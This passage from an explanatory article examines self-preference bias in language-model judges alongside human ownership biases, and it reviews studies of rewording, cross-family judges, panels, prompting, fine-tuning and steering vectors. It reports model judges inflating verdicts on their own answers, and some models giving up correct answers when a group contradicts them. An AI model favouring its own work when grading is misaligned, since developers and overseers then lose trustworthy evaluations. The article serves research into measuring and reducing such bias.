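All four judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers, but overall accuracy hardly improved for two of them. A judge that becomes less likely to pick its own answer will also reject that answer more often when it is right. Across all nine judges, the change in overall accuracy ranged from a 5.35 per cent gain for Llama 3.1 8B to a 2.80 per cent loss for DeepSeek-V3, with an average gain of about 0.8 per cent.

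Synonyms could also have made the answers slightly worse, which would make any judge less likely to choose them. To check this, Mahbub and Feng had 30 people compare 500 answers before and after the change, with five people per answer, and these people saw no difference in quality. Mahbub and Feng also showed the reworded answers to judges that had not written them, whose preferences changed much less.

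They attribute the improvement to judges no longer recognising their own work, but some of their figures don't fit this explanation well. Mistral Small improved the most, yet it identified its own answer only 8.3 per cent of the time before the change and 7.1 per cent after. Perhaps the synonyms made the text less predictable, which could make a judge that favours familiar wording less likely to choose it, whether or not the judge recognises the text as its own.

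When Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough rewording, judges chose their own wrong answers more often. Each judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. Mahbub and Feng argue that once the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. This explains why some preference remains, but not why it grew, since the judge presumably agreed with its own answer before the paraphrase too. A judge may also paraphrase an answer badly if it thinks the answer is wrong. The human check covered the synonyms, not the paraphrases, so it does not rule this out.

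Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations to see whether style or agreement mattered more, so that each option came with the explanation the other model had written for it. The three stronger judges became more willing to choose the rival's correct option when they had written its explanation themselves. The weaker judges became less accurate. Style and agreement both seem to matter, and rewording can remove only the influence of style.

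Rewording may work better for code, because a program can check that the new version does the same thing. When another model restyled the code written by Llama 3.3 70B, Llama as judge more often picked a rival's correct solution over its own incorrect one. Its accuracy in these cases rose from 23 to 55 per cent against GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 39 to 50 per cent against GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B improved against some rivals, but not against GPT-4o. Many of these percentages probably come from a few dozen comparisons or fewer.

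A later control raises doubts about how much self-preference there was to remove. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the reading test with three judges, comparing each judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B backed their own wrong answers 7.6 and 6.5 percentage points less often than other models' wrong answers, so they showed no self-preference. Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own by 6.5 points. Roytburg and colleagues did not report this comparison for the reworded answers, and they did not test DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick, two of the three models in which Mahbub and Feng saw the strongest bias. Substituting synonyms may therefore reduce a real preference in the larger models, but its effect on the smaller ones needs another explanation.

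### A judge from another developer

A developer can avoid the problem of style by never letting a model judge its own work. This matters most for strong models. In Mahbub and Feng's test, DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge than Llama 4 Scout overall, but less accurate when its own answer was wrong. It judged that it had beaten other models 73 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 66 per cent. A developer could use DeepSeek-V3 to judge other models' answers and give DeepSeek-V3's answers to another judge.

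The other judge should probably come from a different company. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and rate one another's answers for qualities such as completeness and correctness. Three trained people also rated every answer. The researchers then fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is

$$\text{score} = \beta S + \gamma \cdot \text{own} + \lambda \cdot \text{family} + \text{other terms}$$

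Here $S$ is the average human rating, and $\beta$ measures how closely the judge follows it. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family did. The other terms account for how generous the judge is and which quality it is rating. In the researchers' invented example, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, so if people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

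The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But nearly all the average scores were above 0.9, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, so a bias of this size could change which of them ranked higher.

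Part of this apparent bias may be real quality that the human ratings missed. The raters' agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same rating 81 per cent of the time. If people overlook some of what makes a strong model's answers good, a judge that scores those answers more accurately will seem to favour that model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from an uninvolved family of models, so missed quality is less likely to be the whole explanation.

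Other evidence suggests that family bias depends on the models. The newer models that ranked medical answers seemed to favour answers from models in their own family nearly as much as their own answers. But when Roytburg and colleagues excluded same-family models' answers from the comparison, their results barely changed. Most of their judges were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and Llama judges had shown no family bias in the other study either.

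Spiliopoulou and colleagues also suggest keeping the biased judge and subtracting its estimated bias from its scores. This requires human ratings for a sample of similar answers. It can correct a model's average score, but it cannot show which individual verdicts were wrong.

An outside judge can have its own biases. Nine of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested marked their own work down, so a developer who replaced one of these with an outside judge might get more lenient scores. Before switching, it makes sense to test both judges on answers whose quality is already known.

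### Panels of judges

Using several models as judges reduces the effect of any one model's preference. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers 2.94 places higher than the other seven judges did. In an average over all eight judges, Sol's ranking would move its answers up by only 2.94 ÷ 8 = 0.37 places. Leaving Sol out would remove that effect, but the panel would still include GPT-5.6 Terra, a related OpenAI model.

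Mahbub and Feng recommend a majority vote, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel drawn from several families, but neither group measured how much this would help. In theory, the gain depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Suppose that three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

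If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. If all three make the same error on 10 per cent of questions and their errors on the rest are independent, the majority is right about 87 per cent of the time.

Models from different companies share some errors. Roytburg and colleagues found enough cases of two models giving the same wrong answer to run one of their checks on 11 judges. They also used a panel of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to decide which open-ended answers were better. Agreement between pairs of these judges ranged from 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They take this as evidence that the panel is reliable, but judges who share a preference for long answers would also agree.

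Panel members should also vote separately. The employees in Angelovski and colleagues' experiment followed their manager's choice, and many language models give up correct answers when a group unanimously contradicts them. If each judge can see the earlier verdicts, or learns which answer the developer's own model preferred, a panel of eight may provide little more information than a single judge.

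## Do warnings, deliberation and training help?

A developer may have no other judge available, and a person pricing a mug usually has to decide alone. Both can still try to change how the judgment is made.

### Asking for fairness or for the other side

Asking people to be fair seems to reduce bias less than giving them something specific to do. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair.

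People who already think they are fair may not know what to do differently when asked to be fair, whereas considering the opposite is a specific task. But these participants were judging evidence and personalities, not things they had chosen, owned or made, so considering the opposite may work less well against self-favouring.

General instructions have also done little for models. Writing essays shifted GPT-4o's ratings of Putin even though the prompt told it to disregard the essays. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed instructions on 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Its questions covered loss aversion, one proposed cause of the endowment effect, but not the effect itself.

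One instruction told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picking the option with the highest total. The instruction raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs.

Extra guidance did not help on three questions about gains, losses and probabilities. Bini and colleagues first added a four-step procedure for the calculation, which did not reduce the biases. They then tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human biases and told the model to avoid those mistakes. This lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of typically human answers by about 20. They suggest that too much information hinders the model, but describing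 the biased answers may instead have made the model more likely to give them. An equally long text on an unrelated subject would help to separate these explanations, because it would add length without describing any bias.

In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried four prompts for reducing choice-supportive bias. They adapted the memory and evaluation tasks from Zhuang's earlier study and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. In the memory task, the bias is the difference in how accurately a model matches features to the option it chose and to those it rejected. In the evaluation task, it is the difference in how favourably the model interprets the neutral features of each. The table gives the average reduction in bias across the four models. Negative figures mean the bias grew.

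| Prompt | Memory task | Evaluation task |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 29.9% | 64.9% |
| Self-debiasing | −68.7% | 55.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −104.7% | 88.2% |
| Counterfactual | −441.3% | 74.0% |

The counterfactual prompt is probably the closest of the four to considering the opposite. It reduced the bias in the evaluation task but greatly increased it in the memory task, where DeepSeek-R1's difference in accuracy grew from about 5 percentage points to 49. Thinking about other choices may help a model interpret a vague feature evenly. But in the memory task the right answer is already in the text, and the model may confuse it with the alternatives it has imagined.

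These percentages don't show the direction of the remaining bias. Before the self-debiasing prompt, DeepSeek-R1's explanations scored 2.07 for the chosen option and −3.30 for the rejected ones. Afterwards they scored −0.46 and 1.76, so they now favoured the rejected options. The gap between the two scores was smaller, so this counts as a 58.8 per cent improvement.

### The order of reasons

In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan applied a similar idea to the price gap. They proposed that people selling a mug think first of reasons to keep it and then of reasons to prefer the money, while people choosing between a mug and cash do the reverse. The first reasons make the later ones harder to recall, so sellers think more highly of the mug than choosers do. When the researchers had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the price gap disappeared. Changing the order could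 also produce a similar gap among people who did not own the mug.

A seller can use this remedy alone by writing down the case for selling first. Nobody seems to have tested it on model judges, although a test would only require changing the prompt. One group of judges could list the strengths of the other answer before those of their own, and a second group could do the reverse. Any effect would have to work differently than it does in people, because a model doesn't forget the later reasons, but the text it has already written does influence what it writes next.

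### Separate criteria and longer reasoning

Another way to structure a model's judgement is to divide it into parts. Yang and colleagues had model judges pick the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. A familiar style can easily influence a general verdict, but it should have less effect on a specific question such as which answer is more accurate.

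In the four judges with the strongest self-preference in the study, this reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. For LongCat-Flash-Chat it fell by 69.9 per cent, from 30.7 percentage points to about 9, so the average reduction for the other three was below 20 per cent. The judges could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones about as well as before.

Scoring on separate criteria doesn't remove every influence of ownership. In Chae and colleagues' study, judges scored story ingredients on four criteria, and the "own" label raised the scores on all of them. Separate criteria may work better against a preference for a style than against a label, because a label can affect the score on each criterion.

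Asking judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict was less effective, and in some cases it slightly increased self-preference. Models trained to reason at length were not clearly fairer either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a self-preference of 12.4 percentage points and the ordinary version 9.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

This seems to conflict with the large improvement from step-by-step reasoning in the evaluation task, but that task asks about features that make an option neither better nor worse, and a model that reasons carefully may notice this. When a judge compares two real answers, its reasoning may only state the standards it used to write its own. If those standards cause the preference, careful reasoning can lead to the same verdict.

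### Having to explain a judgement

People may also judge more carefully if they expect to explain themselves to someone else. In 2002, Constantine Sedikides and colleagues had people write and grade their own essays, much as a model judges its own answer. Writers who expected to explain and defend their grades gave themselves lower ones. The researchers traced this to the writers paying more attention to their essays' weaknesses. However, a lower grade is not always more accurate, since someone who fears embarrassment may mark down a good essay.

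*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. In a 2017 interview with the magazine Government Executive, Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The forms that help are those in which people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

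People who know their audience's view can save effort by adopting it, but people who have already committed to a position may put that effort into defending it. The participants in Sedikides's study had already written their essays, but they learned before grading them that they would have to defend the grades, so they had no earlier grade to justify.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite evidence that accountability can worsen escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing project. A manager who has to answer for the result has a reason to keep the project going in the hope that it will still succeed. Many researchers therefore recommend holding people accountable for how they decide rather than for how things turn out. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people may then put their effort into looking rigorous.

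A developer could tell a model judge that experts will examine its verdict, but no one seems to have tested whether this reduces self-preference. Under Tetlock's conditions, the prompt should come before the model has given any verdict, and it should not reveal what the experts think, because the model might just agree with them. Even then, the effect might be small. A model has no reputation to lose, so the prompt could work only if the model has learned to write more carefully for examiners.

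### Experience in a market

In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) studied whether people lose the endowment effect through practice. He tested people in real marketplaces, including sports card traders, whom he gave other sports memorabilia to see who was reluctant to part with it. People with more trading experience showed a weaker effect, and professional dealers hardly showed it at all, according to *Endowment effects and trader experience* (2003) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

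List's 2004 experiments suggested that the effect of trading experience carries over to other goods. He repeated Knetsch's mug-and-chocolate exchange experiment at a sports-card market, and experienced traders readily swapped one for the other even though they did not deal in either.

Experience might not be the cause, since people who are reluctant to part with their possessions are unlikely to become dealers. To address this objection, List (2011) arranged for some participants to gain experience, rather than comparing people who already differed in it. He found that experience alone could remove the endowment effect.

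What people learn from experience is less clear. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish between not knowing which of two items you prefer and knowing but worrying about what will happen if you trade. They suspected that the worry mattered more, so they made some participants give up their goods in a series of exchanges. In a later test, these participants no longer favoured what they already had.

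On this account, experienced traders have learned that trading is safe, and they may never have overrated their possessions. Experience does not protect traders from every mistake, either. In 2002, List found that professional card dealers could value a set of cards less when it included a few extra cards of poorer quality.

There seems to be no comparable test on models, and it isn't clear that they have an endowment effect to remove. Practice might still help, because the models in Tak and colleagues' experiment named prices that would lose them money. To test this, researchers could let a model trade for many rounds with a record of its losses, then ask it to price a different good. Any improvement would last only while the record stayed in the context, unless the developer also trained the model on it.

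### Teaching people and models about bias

Explicit lessons can reduce bias faster than years of trading. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single session with either a computer game or a video about common biases. The game reduced the biases by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19 per cent at both times. The game may have worked better because it gave people practice and personal feedback.

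Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge showed in 2019 that such training can also affect decisions when nothing reminds people of it. They trained 290 graduate students to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The students also solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing it was connected to the training. Those trained before solving the case were 29 per cent less likely to choose the poor solution that confirmation bias favours. The course timetable determined who was trained first, so the order wasn't random, but the timetable probably had little to do with how biased the students were.

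None of this training covered choice-supportive bias, the endowment effect or the IKEA effect. Confirmation bias is related, since someone who has chosen a house may look for evidence that they chose well. But no one has tested whether training in one bias would reduce the others.

Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned models to reduce choice-supportive bias, which means they trained them further on a fairly small set of examples. They first used language models to invent options with neutral names, such as "Car A" and "Car B", so that a model could not rely on existing opinions. Each option had good features (such as a 40 per cent gain in efficiency), bad ones (a three-month set-up period) and neutral ones (a modular design). Two other language models checked each classification. The researchers also generated varied settings for the decisions, such as a professional buyer thinking about the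 long term.

They then created two kinds of training example. In the first, the model had to assess the same feature as part of a chosen option and as part of a rejected one. The reference answer classified the feature by its content, so a modular design remained neutral in both cases. In the second, the model had to choose using only the facts provided, then say which features belonged to which option, with some false features mixed in. The model being trained generated the reference answers. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of the first kind, then on 500 of the second.

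The fine-tuned models had 81.5 per cent less bias in the memory task and 94.3 per cent less in the evaluation task. Both figures are averages over the four models. For the memory task, Zhuang and colleagues calculated each model's bias as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{|P| + |N|}{2}$$

$P$ is the model's accuracy on the good features of the chosen option minus its accuracy on those of the rejected options, and $N$ is the same difference for bad features. For GPT-4o mini, $P$ fell from 0.321 to −0.068 and $N$ from 0.096 to zero. The bias therefore fell by 84 per cent, from 0.209 to 0.034.

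The model's accuracy on the good features of rejected options rose from 34.0 to 53.4 per cent, but its accuracy on those of the chosen option fell from 66.1 to 46.6 per cent. The score improves as the two accuracies get closer, so a model can improve its score by making more mistakes about the option it chose.

In the evaluation task, GPT-4o's bias fell from 5.30 points to 0.20. Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.46 to 0.04, a 91 per cent reduction but a change of less than half a point.

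The model was trained to call neutral features neutral, and the evaluation task has it interpret features of the same kind. The test features were new, drawn from product reviews and a film database, so the model had not memorised the answers. But it might still favour its choice when features are mixed or their value depends on the user's needs. Similarly, a person who has learned to resist a bias in exercises may miss it at work, which is why Sellier and colleagues used a business case.

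Training only on the examples about chosen and rejected features reduced bias by 88.2 per cent in the evaluation task but increased it by 20.5 per cent in the memory task. Training only on the factual examples reduced it in both, by 54.2 per cent in the memory task and 38.8 per cent in the evaluation task. Since training that reduces the bias in one task can worsen it in another, it may not help a coding agent that reviews its own work.

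A fine-tuned model doesn't gradually forget the lesson as a trained person can, because the lesson is stored in its weights. However, the developer may need to repeat the fine-tuning for each new model.

### Too much self-doubt

A remedy for self-favouring can also make a judge reject good work because the work is its own. In 2025, Roytburg and colleagues tried to remove self-preference from model judges with steering vectors. One way to make such a vector is to record a model's internal activity on examples that show the bias and on examples that do not. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

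$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{biased}} - \bar{h}_{\text{fair}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activity in each set. Subtracting a multiple of $v$ from the model's activity while it judges should reduce the bias without changing the model's weights.

The vectors reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97 per cent, much more than prompting or a form of fine-tuning did. But they were unreliable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer or when it agreed with unbiased judges. The researchers concluded that self-preference does not correspond to one simple pattern of activity.

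The cost of losing right verdicts depends on how good the judge was to begin with. Suppose that a judge chooses between two answers and is right a share $a$ of the time. A remedy makes it correct a share $f$ of its wrong verdicts and abandon a share $d$ of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)f - ad$$

If the judge is right 80 per cent of the time, and a remedy leads it to correct half its mistakes but abandon a tenth of its right verdicts, its accuracy rises by 2 percentage points (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1). If it is right 95 per cent of the time, its accuracy falls by 7 points, because it has fewer mistakes to correct and more right verdicts to lose. A remedy that helped an older model could therefore make a newer, more accurate one worse.

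Tsui tested self-correction and found that adding the word "Wait" after a model's faulty answer reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The word may have prompted the models to look again, much as considering the opposite does for people. But every answer in the test contained an error, so the test could not show whether "Wait" also leads models to abandon right answers.

Some models already underrate their own answers. Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice far too much weight when its first answer was hidden. Training it to stick to its answers less could make it abandon them after almost any objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own work down more than any other judge Yang and colleagues tested, and they suspect it overcorrects. Warning such a judge against favouring itself could make it less accurate.

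To measure both effects, researchers would have to test a remedy on right and wrong answers, with good and bad objections to each. Zhuang and colleagues checked their fine-tuned models for side effects with a test of social stereotypes, and scores rose slightly, from 90.9 to 91.6 per cent. But that test does not measure whether a model will still defend a good choice.
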